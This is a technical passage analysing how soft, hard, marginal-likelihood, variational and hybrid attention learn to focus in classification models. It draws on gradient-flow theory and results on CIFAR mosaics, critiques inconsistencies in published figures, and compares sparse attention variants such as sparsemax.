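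Using only the largest attention weights reduces the computation needed for prediction. Deng and colleagues kept the top five, rescaled them to sum to 1 and ignored the other source words. Translation quality was almost unchanged, although the model became somewhat worse at predicting individual words.

### Sampling and its noise

Training with the hard loss can avoid the extra classifier runs by sampling. The hard loss is an average over segments, so the loss on a single segment $j$, drawn with probability $a_j$, can serve as an estimate. This doesn't work directly for the marginal-likelihood loss, which is the log of an average, because the sampled loss still equals the hard loss on average.

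The gradient needs an extra term because the focus model controls which segment the method draws. The estimated direction of improvement is

$$\nabla \log \pi_y(x_j) + \big(\log \pi_y(x_j) - B\big)\, \nabla \log a_j$$

The first part trains the classifier on the sampled segment. The second part raises that segment's weight if it did better than a baseline $B$ and lowers it if it did worse. If $B$ doesn't depend on the sampled segment, it doesn't change the average of the estimates, but a good choice of $B$ makes them less noisy.

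In the two-segment example, the exact gradient for the first segment's focus score is 0.53, so training should raise the score. With $B = 0$, drawing the first segment gives an estimate of −0.04 and drawing the second gives 1.38. The average over draws is correct, but six draws in ten lower the score slightly. Deng and colleagues use the log-probability from soft attention as the baseline, which is −0.497 here. The two estimates become 0.16 and 1.08, so both raise the score, and their standard deviation falls from 0.70 to 0.45.

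The noise is worse when a model makes several choices before it gets any feedback. *Saccader* (2019) describes a model that classifies photographs from a sequence of small patches, chosen from 361 locations. In the last stage of training, the model's choice of locations earns a reward of 1 if its answer after six patches is right and 0 otherwise. There are about two quadrillion sequences of six different locations, and training samples two per image. An untrained model would rarely earn a reward, so an earlier stage teaches it to start with the locations where the classifier responds most strongly. With this preparation, the model classified 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly while using less than a third of each image.

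Deng and colleagues separated the effect of the noise from that of the hard loss by training networks of the same design in several ways, on German-to-English translation and on questions about images. BLEU measures how well the word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation. Higher scores are better on both tasks.

| Training method | Translation (BLEU) | Questions about images |
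|---|---|---|
| Soft | 32.77 | 58.93 |
| Marginal-likelihood | 33.29 | 60.33 |
| Hard, exact loss | 31.40 | 57.60 |
| Hard, one sample | 31.00 | 56.30 |
| Variational, one sample | 33.30 | 57.52 |

Hard attention did worse than soft attention even with the exact loss, so sampling noise explains only part of its shortfall. The rest comes from the loss, and Deng and colleagues conclude that Jensen's inequality gives a poor bound here. They predicted with the marginal-likelihood rule for every method except soft attention, so these results don't show how well hard attention works when it classifies only the top-scoring segment.

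Their own method, variational attention, tightens the bound. During training, a second network receives the correct output as well as the input and proposes weights $q$ for where the output came from. The loss is

$$L_{\text{var}} = -\sum_j q_j \log \pi_y(x_j) + \sum_j q_j \log \frac{q_j}{a_j}$$

where the second sum is a penalty for differing from the attention weights. Setting $q = a$ gives the hard loss. The best choice of $q$ is the probability of each alignment once the label is known, and it gives exactly the marginal-likelihood loss. In the example, this choice puts 0.54/0.58, or 0.93, on the first segment, and the loss falls from 0.984 to 0.545. Variational attention matched marginal-likelihood attention on translation with one sample per step, but on questions about images it scored below soft attention.

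The methods also differed in how widely they spread attention. On translation, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.24 for soft attention, 0.82 for marginal-likelihood attention and 0.05 for hard attention with the exact loss. These values correspond to an even spread over about 3.5, 2.3 and 1.05 words, respectively.

### When a right answer guarantees good focus

Of the three prediction rules, the earlier bound applies only to hard attention's, an advantage that these scores don't capture. A model that uses this rule can't have an accuracy above $\mathrm{FT} + 1/C$ if the $C$ classes are equally likely, the background is independent of the label and the focus model scores each segment separately.

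The classifier receives a background segment only when the foreground loses, but the second term cannot be reduced to $(1-\mathrm{FT})/C$, because the foreground can lose in exactly the cases where the classifier's answer to the background is right. The model that worked by elimination reaches the bound this way.

If the classes are not equally likely, the share of the largest class replaces $1/C$. Separate scoring is essential because a focus model that reads the whole input could choose a different background segment for each class and so pass the label to the classifier, much as Bai and colleagues' model did with filler tokens.

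Soft attention has no such guarantee. When a nearly equally weighted average is enough to identify the class, as in the six-class experiment, accuracy could be 100% even if the foreground always ranked last.

The marginal-likelihood rule has no such guarantee either. With nine segments and three classes, a model could put a weight of 0.1 on the foreground segment and 0.1125 on each background segment. If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1 for the foreground segment and gives each class one third for any background segment, the correct class gets 0.4 overall and the others get 0.3 each. The model then always predicts the correct class, though with low confidence, while giving the foreground segment the lowest weight.

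### A published result that breaks the bound

Two of Pandey and colleagues' hard-attention results break this bound. One model has 97.3% accuracy against a bound of about 45%, and the other has 84.9% against a bound of 44%. Chance can't explain these gaps, because the test set had 3,000 mosaics and the standard error of the accuracy is therefore below 1 percentage point. Averaging over several training runs can't explain them either, because if every run satisfies the bound, so does the average.

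Pandey and colleagues say that they predict from the top-scoring segment, but the figures might come from another rule. Sampling a segment according to its weight would not explain them. Sampling is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and taking the top-scoring segment, so the same proof applies, with the average foreground weight in place of FT. The weights in these models were so concentrated that this raises the limit only to about 49%. The marginal-likelihood rule could in principle produce the reported accuracy, but the foreground has so little weight that the classifier would have to be almost perfectly undecided about every background segment.

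A mistake in the FT figures seems more likely. Both figures, 12.1% and 10.6%, are within two standard errors of chance, as one would expect if the model's choice had been compared with the wrong position. If the accuracy figures are right and the models did use the hard rule, the bound implies that the true FT was at least 64% for the first model and 52% for the second. That would remove one of the paper's main reasons for rejecting hard attention. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct, but rerunning the code with the stated prediction rule and checking the recorded foreground positions should be.

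## Why the three methods learn to focus differently

The loss affects how a model gets from nearly equal weights to concentrated ones. Training normally changes the focus model and the classifier together, so it is hard to tell which is limiting the other. Vashisht and Ramaswamy separated the two by fixing the focus and training only the classifier.

### Holding the focus fixed

In the fixed-focus experiment, the foreground segment gets the same weight $\alpha$ in every mosaic, and the $m-1$ background segments share the rest equally. Setting $\alpha$ to $1/m$ imitates an untrained focus model, and setting it to 1 imitates a perfect one. The experimenter has to know where the foreground is, so this is useful only for studying training. With the foreground at position $z$, the three losses become

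$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\log \pi_y\Big(\alpha x_z + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq z} x_j\Big)$$

$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\alpha \log \pi_y(x_z) - \tfrac{1-\alpha}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq z} \log \pi_y(x_j)$$

$$L_{\text{marg}} = -\log\Big(\alpha\, \pi_y(x_z) + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{m-1}\sum_{j\neq z} \pi_y(x_j)\Big)$$

The paper prints the second term of the hard loss with a plus sign. That must be a misprint, because with a plus sign the classifier could push the loss towards minus infinity by giving the correct class almost no probability on background pictures. The derivations in the appendix use the right sign.

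Raising $\alpha$ makes classification easier under all three losses. With soft attention, the foreground becomes stronger in the blended picture, so the classes move further apart. With hard attention, the classifier always sees single, unblended pictures, but a share $1-\alpha$ of the total weight falls on background pictures whose labels are unrelated to their content. A frog may be labelled "car" in one mosaic and "bird" in the next. Marginal-likelihood attention also trains on these mislabelled pictures, but a good prediction on the foreground partly makes up for them.

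Vashisht and Ramaswamy ran the experiment on 10,000 CIFAR-10 mosaics with five segments. The soft loss eventually went to zero for moderately large $\alpha$, and its curves hardly differed among the larger values of $\alpha$. The hard and marginal-likelihood losses levelled off above zero whenever $\alpha$ was below 1. The marginal-likelihood loss generally fell fastest at the start and settled lower than the hard loss, which barely changed when $\alpha$ was small.

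### Where each loss ends up

The levels at which the losses settle follow from a short calculation. Suppose the classifier can tell foreground from background perfectly and has unlimited data. It can then give the correct class a probability of 1 on every foreground segment. On a background segment, each of the $C$ classes is correct equally often, whatever the picture shows, so the best it can do is to give each class $1/C$. Substituting these values gives

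$$L_{\text{hard}} = (1-\alpha)\log C, \qquad L_{\text{marg}} = -\log\Big(\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{C}\Big)$$

The soft loss can reach zero if the blended picture always reveals the class. Pandey and colleagues showed in their six-class experiment that this can happen even when every segment has the same weight.

These floors assume unlimited data. With 10,000 mosaics of five segments, many background pictures appear only once, so each is seen with only one label. A flexible classifier could memorise those labels and push the training loss below the floor without learning anything useful.

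### The focus improvement incentive

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then asked how much the loss would fall if $\alpha$ rose slightly while the classifier stayed as it was. They call this the focus improvement incentive:

$$I = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\Big]$$

In practice, they raised $\alpha$ by 0.01 and recorded the drop in the loss. A large incentive means that training strongly pushes the model to put more weight on the foreground.

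For the perfectly trained classifier above, the incentive is $\log C$ with hard attention, $(1-1/C)/(\alpha+(1-\alpha)/C)$ with marginal-likelihood attention, and zero with soft attention. With three classes and $\alpha = 0.6$, the values are as follows.

| Method | Final loss | Remaining incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.439 | 1.099 |
| Marginal-likelihood | 0.310 | 0.909 |

The soft-attention model would gain nothing by putting more weight on the foreground, although 40% of its weight is still on the background. The hard-attention model would gain about 0.011 for each additional percentage point of foreground weight, whether $\alpha$ is 0.6 or 0.9.

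This applies to the end of training. Partway through, the measured incentive for hard attention was small at low $\alpha$ and grew as $\alpha$ rose. For soft attention, it fell as $\alpha$ rose and became negligible near $\alpha = 1$. For marginal-likelihood attention, it also fell, but less steeply, and stayed clearly above zero. The incentive for hard attention was small at low $\alpha$ because the foreground contributes little to the loss there, so the classifier learns it slowly. Until the classifier can recognise a bird, the focus model has little incentive to focus on one.

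### A model that can be solved

To follow both networks at once, Vashisht and Ramaswamy used an artificial version of the mosaic task, the linear-orthogonal setting. It has three assumptions about the data:

1. Every foreground segment of class $k$ is the same vector, $v_k$, and the vectors for different classes are at right angles to each other. (The derivation also gives them length 1.)
2. The background segments average to zero.
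3. Every background segment is at right angles to all the foreground vectors.

The focus model and the classifier are both linear and start at zero. Training uses gradient flow, which follows the exact gradient of the expected loss in infinitely small steps. Two numbers, $\mu$ and $\nu$, then describe the entire model at any time. The classifier's weight vector for class $k$ is $\mu\,(v_k - \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k'} v_{k'})$, and the focus model's weight vector is $\nu \sum_k v_k$. So $\mu$ measures how strongly the classifier separates the classes, and $\nu$ is the foreground segment's score, while every background segment scores zero.

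All mosaics therefore have the same foreground weight, and the fixed-focus setting arises by itself, with an $\alpha$ that grows during training:

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{\nu}}{e^{\nu}+m-1}, \qquad \beta = \frac{e^{\mu}}{e^{\mu}+C-1}$$

Here $\beta$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class when it receives the foreground alone. Write $Z = \alpha\beta + (1-\alpha)/C$ for the probability under the marginal-likelihood rule. The classifier then improves at these rates:

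$$\text{soft: } \frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{e^{\alpha\mu}+C-1} \qquad \text{hard: } \frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{e^{\mu}+C-1} \qquad \text{marginal: } \frac{d\mu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{e^{\mu}+C-1}\cdot\frac{\beta}{Z}$$

The paper's three equations for $\nu$ look unrelated, but they all rearrange into the same form:

$$\frac{d\nu}{dt} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{C}\, I$$

where $I$ is the focus improvement incentive of each method:

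$$I_{\text{soft}} = \frac{(C-1)\,\mu}{e^{\alpha\mu}+C-1}, \qquad I_{\text{hard}} = \log(C\beta), \qquad I_{\text{marg}} = \frac{\beta - 1/C}{Z}$$

So in this model the incentive drives the focus, and the methods differ only in $I$ and in how fast $\mu$ grows.

The equations also reproduce the measured curves. With 20 classes and a classifier trained for 1,000 units of time at a fixed $\alpha$, the incentive for soft attention is 2.35 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and 0.27 at $\alpha = 0.8$. Between the same two values, the incentive rises from 1.87 to 2.97 for hard attention and falls from 9.24 to 1.17 for marginal-likelihood attention.

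### Why soft attention stalls and hard attention doesn't

The three methods behave identically at the very start. When $\mu$ is zero, there is no incentive to improve the focus, because a classifier that has learned nothing gives the same answer wherever the weight is. The classifier learns first, at a rate of $\alpha/C$ under every loss. While $\mu$ is small, all three incentives are about $\mu(1-1/C)$, and they diverge as the classifier improves.

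The table shows how fast $\nu$ grows at three stages of focus, with 20 classes, 20 segments and a fairly strong classifier ($\mu = 8$).

| Method | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.0176 | 0.0532 | 0.0020 |
| Hard | 0.0071 | 0.0314 | 0.0239 |
| Marginal-likelihood | 0.0231 | 0.0297 | 0.0094 |

At a foreground weight of 0.05, the value for an untrained model, soft attention improves its focus two and a half times as fast as hard attention. The blended input contains so little of the foreground that the correct class gets a probability of only 0.07, and a small increase in $\alpha$ helps a lot because the classifier multiplies it by 8. Hard attention's incentive is smaller because it can never exceed $\log C$, or 3.0.

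By $\alpha = 0.8$ the order has reversed. Soft attention now gives the correct class a probability of 0.97, so it has almost no loss left to remove. Hard attention still has a loss of 3.0 on every background segment, weighted by the 20% of attention that the background receives, and it can reduce this loss only by moving that weight to the foreground. With this classifier, hard attention becomes faster than soft attention at a foreground weight of about 0.43.

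Marginal-likelihood attention is the fastest method at 0.05, slightly the slowest at 0.3, and second fastest at 0.8. Its overall advantage comes partly from the classifier, which learns quickly under this loss when $\alpha$ is small. In Vashisht and Ramaswamy's simulations of the full model, marginal-likelihood attention converged fastest, and hard attention ended with the largest $\nu$.

Soft attention doesn't stop completely. Late in training, the equations give approximately

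$$1-\alpha \approx \frac{2C}{(C-1)(\log t)^2} \ \text{(soft)}, \qquad 1-\alpha \approx \frac{C}{t\log C} \ \text{(hard)}, \qquad 1-\alpha \approx \frac{C^2}{(C-1)\,t} \ \text{(marginal)}$$

for the weight still on the background. To cut this weight to a quarter, hard and marginal-likelihood attention need about four times as much training. Soft attention needs roughly the square of the training time, so that a model that has taken 1,000 steps would need about a million.

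*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) proves a related result without a hidden position. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion train a set of vectors and their softmax weights together on a logistic loss, towards one fixed target. The loss goes to zero and all the weight ends up on a single vector, even though an even spread could also have fitted the target. Their upper bound on the other weights shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so this concentration too may be slow. None of the vectors is the right one, so the weight goes to whichever was slightly ahead at the start. Concentrated attention can therefore be a by-product of training and does not by itself show that the model has found anything.

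### From the equations to the heat maps

In the focus-prediction heat maps for CIFAR-10 mosaics, soft attention produces confident answers but often an intermediate foreground weight, so many cases are in the middle columns and few are in the middle rows. With hard attention, the foreground weight is nearly always below 0.2 or above 0.8, but the answers are less confident. Marginal-likelihood attention leaves few cases in the middle of either scale, and its top-right cell, SAIF, is often the fullest of the three.

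Vashisht and Ramaswamy attribute the soft pattern to the vanishing incentive. For hard attention, they argue that the incentive is small when the foreground weight is low and large once it is moderate, so a mosaic's foreground weight either stays near $1/m$ or rises to 1.

The hard-attention gradient makes the second argument more precise. For one mosaic, training raises the score of segment $j$ in proportion to

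$$a_j\Big(\log \pi_y(x_j) - \sum_{k} a_k \log \pi_y(x_k)\Big)$$

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the bird and one third on the background, the push on the bird's score is 0.09 when the bird's weight is 0.1, and 0.25 when it is 0.5. If the classifier gives the correct class a lower probability on the bird than on the background, the push is negative and the bird's weight falls. The bird's weight in a mosaic therefore tends to move away from intermediate values, becoming either high or low.

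The less confident answers also make sense, because when hard attention selects a background picture, a well-trained classifier should give each of the three classes a probability of about one third. The case then falls in the row from 0.2 to 0.4.

But the linear-orthogonal setting can't account for the left-hand side of the heat maps. In that setting, the foreground outranks every background segment as soon as training begins, under all three losses, so FT and accuracy are both 100% from then on. SAIF jumps from 0% to 100% when the slower of its two scores passes 0.8. In terms of the threshold curves, the equations describe confidence, or how quickly a model concentrates on the right segment. They assume good ranking, so they leave out models that settle on the wrong segment, such as those that worked by elimination.

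This follows from the assumptions. They place the background at right angles to everything the classifier uses, so it dilutes the foreground without distorting it. In a blend of real photographs, a frog does distort the bird, which pushes soft attention harder to sharpen its focus. The assumptions also make all foreground segments of a class identical, so no bird is harder to find than another.

### The same race in a transformer layer

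If soft attention stalls because the classifier removes the focus model's training signal too early, slowing the classifier or speeding up the focus model should help. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) tested this in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, using a single transformer layer that predicts the next word. One set of weights, the query-key circuit, determines where the layer attends, and another, the output-value circuit, turns the attended words into a prediction. They used artificial sentences in which some words identify the type of sentence and others occur in every type.

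They repeated the fixed-focus experiment, with $\alpha$ now the total weight on the informative words. The result depended on how they wrote the output-value circuit. When they wrote it as a product of two matrices, the loss came close to zero with only 20% of the attention on informative words. The incentive to focus lasted until that share reached about 40%, then faded rapidly. A single matrix can represent the same functions, but it learned more slowly, and the incentive stayed high over a wider range.

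They then trained complete layers until the loss was 0.001 or less, with five random seeds. All versions predicted confidently. The version with two matrices in both circuits had many cases in the top-left corner of the heat map, where a model is right but puts little weight on the informative words. Raising the learning rate of the query-key circuit moved cases towards the top-right corner in every version, without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because only the relative learning speed changed, while the loss and the functions the layer could represent stayed the same. It also means that the stall is not a fixed property of soft attention. In the linear-orthogonal setting, a focus model that learns $r$ times as fast eventually leaves about $1/r$ as much weight on the background.

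### Single-location regression

Other theoretical work studies a similar problem with less restrictive data. In single-location regression, introduced by Marion and colleagues, the input is a sequence of random vectors called tokens. The relevant token, whose position is hidden, has a mean in the direction $k^*$, and all the other tokens have mean zero. The output is the relevant token's component along another direction $v^*$, plus noise. A model has to learn $k^*$ to find the token and $v^*$ to read it, just as a focus-classify model has to learn $f$ and $g$.

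When the position is uniformly random and the sequence is long, the best linear predictor does no better than always predicting zero. Marion and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the expected squared error brings their attention model's two vectors, $k$ and $v$, to $k^*$ and $v^*$, or to $-k^*$ and $-v^*$, which give the same predictions.

The proof has two important restrictions. It replaces the softmax with erf, which gives each token a weight between −1 and 1 independently of the other tokens. It also covers only starting points where $k$ is orthogonal to $v^*$ and $v$, and $v$ is orthogonal to $k^*$. Choosing such a starting point exactly would require already knowing $k^*$ and $v^*$, although random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal.

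Training from random starts recovered both directions when Marion and colleagues gradually reduced $\lambda$, a factor that multiplies the scores. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.9, $v$ aligned almost perfectly, but the alignment of $k$ stuck at about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.1, some runs recovered both directions and others neither, yet the final error was low in every run. In the runs that recovered neither, $k$ and $v$ may have swapped roles. For small inputs, erf is nearly a straight line, so each token contributes roughly the product of its components along $k$ and $v$, which stays the same if the two are swapped. If so, the weights in those runs would reflect the content of the tokens rather than the position of the relevant one, even though the predictions were good.

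Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, restore the softmax and prove that, with the right parameters, softmax attention is as accurate as any predictor can be on this task, while attention with linear weights is not. As in selective dependence classification, the probability that a given token is the relevant one is exactly a softmax of separate scores. The proof does not establish whether training finds the right parameters. In their simulations, local optimisation from random starts matched the predicted error very closely, but they also found other local minima and have no proof that training avoids them. Their formula for limited data relies on the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

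The squared error makes single-location regression a poor test of whether soft attention stalls. Because the output is a linear function of the relevant token, applying that function to the average of the tokens gives the same result as applying it to each token and averaging the outputs, so soft and marginal-likelihood prediction coincide. Any weight left on the background also adds error. Suppose there are ten tokens, each with a value of variance 1, and the relevant one has a fixed weight of 0.6. Even after the best rescaling, the background leaves an error of 4.7% of the variance. The error falls to 0.7% at a weight of 0.8 and reaches zero only at a weight of 1. A classifier trained on $-\log s_y$, by contrast, can remove the corresponding loss by becoming more confident.

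*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) is closer to the mosaic task because its results cover the logistic loss. Its positive examples contain a weak signal in a few randomly placed tokens, and its negative examples are pure noise, which makes this a form of multiple-instance learning. With the best parameters, attention can detect a signal whose strength grows like $\sqrt{2\log L}$ for $L$ tokens, whereas a classifier that averages all the tokens needs the strength to grow like $\sqrt{L}$. For 196 tokens, these values are 3.2 and 14.

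In Barnfield and colleagues' analysis, training begins as it does in the linear-orthogonal setting. The first gradient step changes only the classifier, and the focus can't move until the second. After two steps, the focus vector lines up with the signal, and the alignment becomes nearly perfect as the data grow. For some settings, however, the vector points in exactly the wrong direction, so the model attends to noise. Barnfield and colleagues then freeze the focus and train only the classifier, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the incentive would later have faded.

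Other extensions use several attention mechanisms, or heads, side by side. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) find that all heads first learn the average direction of the signal and later separate to follow its variations. Standard softmax is then generally no longer optimal, because it forces each head's weights to sum to one, so heads that have learned nothing useful still add noise.

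The amount of data also matters. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) shows, again using the replica method, that heads in this model start to recover distinct features only above certain thresholds in the number of training examples, with the strongest features first. Below a threshold and with little regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the heads can still differ, but only because they have fitted chance patterns in the training sample. The linear-orthogonal theorems have no such threshold because they assume unlimited data, but there might well be one for the mosaics of twenty photographs, where the model has only 10,000 training examples.

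## Hybrid attention and the results on images

Soft attention improves its focus quickly and then stalls, while hard attention starts slowly but keeps shifting weight towards the foreground. Vashisht and Ramaswamy therefore ran them in sequence. Hybrid attention trains the focus model and the classifier with the soft loss, then continues training both with the hard loss, changing nothing else.

### What happens at the switch

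Suppose soft training has left a bird with a weight of 0.6 and a frog with 0.4, and the classifier confidently answers "bird" for the blend. The soft loss is near zero, so there is almost no gradient to move the remaining weight off the frog. After the switch, the classifier receives the two pictures separately. It has never trained on an unblended frog, so it may well misclassify one. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on the bird and 0.05 on the frog, the hard loss is 1.20, and the gradient pushes the bird's score up with a strength of 0.72. Even if the classifier has learned to give each of the three classes a probability of one third on frogs, the gradient still pushes the bird's score up with a strength of 0.26.

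This assumes that the bird already has more weight than the frog, or at least that the classifier does better on the bird. The hard stage does little to correct a model that works by elimination. On the class 2 mosaics of the earlier example, hard attention would select a background segment and get the right answer with almost no loss, so FT would stay at 67%.

Vashisht and Ramaswamy contrast their method with that of Xu and colleagues, whose hard attention for captions also mixed in soft attention. Vashisht and Ramaswamy describe that mixture as an unintentional random choice made in each epoch (one pass through the training data), but Xu and colleagues introduced it deliberately, to stabilize the noisy gradient of hard attention. For each image, with a probability of 0.5, they replaced the sampled segment with the weighted average. The methods differ in when they use soft attention. Random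 mixing uses it throughout training, whereas the hybrid uses it while the focus is poor and then drops it. Nobody has compared the two on mosaics, so it isn't clear how much the timing matters.

### The results on mosaics

The table shows the 2023 results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 mosaics, with the ratio of SAIF to accuracy added. All figures are percentages.

| Mosaics | Measure | Hard | Soft | Hybrid | Marginal-likelihood |
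|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 segments | SAIF | 37.8 | 37.1 | 59.0 | 62.0 |
| | Accuracy | 63.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 77.9 |
| | Ratio | 60 | 49 | 77 | 80 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 segments | SAIF | 1.9 | 23.8 | 38.2 | 47.2 |
| | Accuracy | 42.1 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 71.0 |
| | Ratio | 5 | 37 | 58 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100, 5 segments | SAIF | 13.6 | 79.2 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| | Accuracy | 46.6 | 83.2 | 80.0 | 79.7 |
| | Ratio | 29 | 95 | 104 | 97 |
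| CIFAR-100, 20 segments | SAIF | 1.7 | 67.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| | Accuracy | 8.2 | 72.2 | 71.0 | 69.0 |
| | Ratio | 21 | 93 | 94 | 96 |

Vashisht and Ramaswamy conclude that the hybrid seems to have a higher SAIF than soft attention without affecting accuracy. This is true for CIFAR-10, where SAIF rose by 22 points with five segments and by 14 with twenty, and accuracy rose slightly both times.

It isn't true for CIFAR-100. With twenty segments, SAIF stayed level and accuracy fell by 1.2 points. With five segments, reported accuracy fell by 3.2 points and SAIF appeared to rise, but as noted earlier, those SAIF and accuracy figures can't both be correct. If the accuracy of 80.0% is correct, SAIF can't be above 80.0%, so the hybrid's SAIF was at most 0.8 points higher than soft attention's. If the accuracy figure is the mistake, accuracy may not have fallen.

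There was also much less to gain on CIFAR-100, because 93% to 95% of soft attention's right answers already came with strong focus and high confidence. One possible reason is that these models had 50,000 training mosaics instead of 10,000. Another is that CIFAR-100 has more classes, which probably makes a blended picture harder to classify, so training continues to favor focus. The experiments changed both at once, so they can't separate the two effects.

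#### How much of this could be chance?

These figures have no error bars and may come from twelve runs or from one, but results from similar models suggest how much they might vary. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, trained image classifiers that select a small share of an image's patches and classify the image using only those, with ten seeds for each model. Without extra help, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs ranged from 0.5 to 5.4 points.

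If accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.8 points between runs, as it did for two of the six models, the difference between two averages of twelve runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the difference between two single runs has one of about 4. Either way, the SAIF gains on CIFAR-10 are too large to be due to chance, unless SAIF varies far more than accuracy does. The three accuracy changes of about 1 point could easily be due to chance. The fall of 3.2 points is probably real if each result is an average of twelve runs, but not clearly so if each comes from a single run.

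#### Better focus or just more confidence?

More seriously, Vashisht and Ramaswamy report neither FT nor a threshold curve for the hybrid. The hard loss rewards sharper weights, which can raise SAIF without changing which segment ranks first. The rise from 37.1% to 59.0% may therefore include many mosaics where soft attention had already ranked the right picture first.

We can roughly estimate the hybrid's FT from its accuracy. Suppose the hybrid predicts from the top-scoring segment and is right a third of the time when that segment is background. Its 76.6% accuracy then requires an FT of at least 65%. If soft attention's FT was also around 65%, sharpening alone could explain the whole gain. A simple control would be to multiply the soft model's focus scores by two or three after training and measure SAIF again.

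### Equal compute

The comparison gave every method the same computing time, so soft attention could make more passes through the data because it needs fewer classifier runs per training example. But every method also has to run the focus model on every segment, which limits this advantage. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the focus model and the classifier have the same design, so one run of either should take about the same time. A training example with five segments then needs six network runs for soft attention and ten for marginal-likelihood attention. With twenty segments, it needs 21 and 40. Soft attention therefore gets at most about twice as many passes through the data as marginal-likelihood attention.

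Even with that handicap, marginal-likelihood attention had the highest SAIF and accuracy on both kinds of CIFAR-10 mosaic. At twenty segments, its SAIF was 9 points higher than the hybrid's. Anyone with enough compute to classify every segment has little reason to prefer the hybrid on these mosaics. The hybrid would be useful mainly in tasks such as captioning, where there are too many possible alignments to compute the exact marginal-likelihood loss. The appendix also doesn't give the split of time between the hybrid's two stages on mosaics, which makes the result harder to reproduce.

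### The collapse of hard attention

With twenty segments, hard attention almost failed to learn. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 42.1%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and its SAIF was below 2%. At the start of training, its classifier receives pictures with equal weight, and only one in twenty has a meaningful label. The classifier therefore learns very little about birds, and the focus model gains very little by selecting one.

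The hybrid supports this explanation. Its second stage uses the same hard loss on the same mosaics, yet the hybrid reached a SAIF of 38.2%. The hard loss can evidently work with twenty segments if the focus is good enough when the second stage begins.

Hard attention can also succeed when trained from scratch. On mosaics of nine CIFAR-10 photographs, Pandey and colleagues report that it reached 92.1% accuracy and 87.6% FT, compared with 63.3% accuracy on mosaics of only five photographs in 2023. For the nine-photograph mosaics, they used 30,000 training examples instead of 10,000, networks with six convolutional layers instead of three, and the Adam optimiser instead of stochastic gradient descent. More data alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since hard attention also did badly on five-segment CIFAR-100 mosaics with 50,000 training examples. The 2023 figures for hard attention may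 reflect the training set-up as much as the loss.

### Making the weights sparse

Another way to concentrate the weights is to build sparsity into the attention itself, so that most segments get a weight at or near zero. Pandey and colleagues noticed in preliminary experiments that when a model gave the right answer with the wrong focus, its weights were usually spread out. Restricting the weight to one or a few segments might therefore put it on the right one. They tested this on the nine-segment mosaics, using three modified versions of soft attention as well as hard attention.

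The simplest change is an entropy penalty, which adds a small multiple of the entropy of the attention weights to the loss. This entropy is lowest when one segment has all the weight.

Sparsemax replaces the softmax. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, define it as the list of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the scores in ordinary Euclidean distance. In practice, this means subtracting the same number $\theta$ from every score and replacing any negative result with zero:

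$$a_j = \max\big(0,\ f(x_j) - \theta\big), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j a_j = 1$$

For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, $\theta$ is 0.3 and the sparsemax weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, sparsemax puts all the weight on the first segment, as it does whenever one score exceeds every other by at least 1.

Spherical softmax squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares, so a score close to zero gets almost no weight and a large negative score gets a lot. For example, scores of −3, 1 and 1 produce weights of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09, which gives the lowest score the highest weight. Martins and Astudillo point out that sparsemax, unlike spherical softmax, always keeps the order of the scores.

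The table shows the results, mostly averaged over three runs. In the upper half, the networks average raw pixels (or select a picture, with hard attention). In the lower half, they do the same with the output of an inner layer of the focus model. "Segments used" is the average number of segments with a weight above 0.01.

| Method | Accuracy | FT | Segments used | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raw pixels** | | | | |
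| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 1.03 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 0.81 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 1.06 |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| **Inner layer** | | | | |
| Softmax | 95.1% | 86.2% | 4.7 | 1.13 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 95.4% | 83.6% | 3.6 | 0.85 |
| Sparsemax | 94.2% | 85.5% | 2.5 | 0.71 |
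| Spherical softmax | 95.1% | 91.3% | 4.8 | 1.27 |
| Hard attention | 74.5% | 86.5% | 1.5 | 0.12 |

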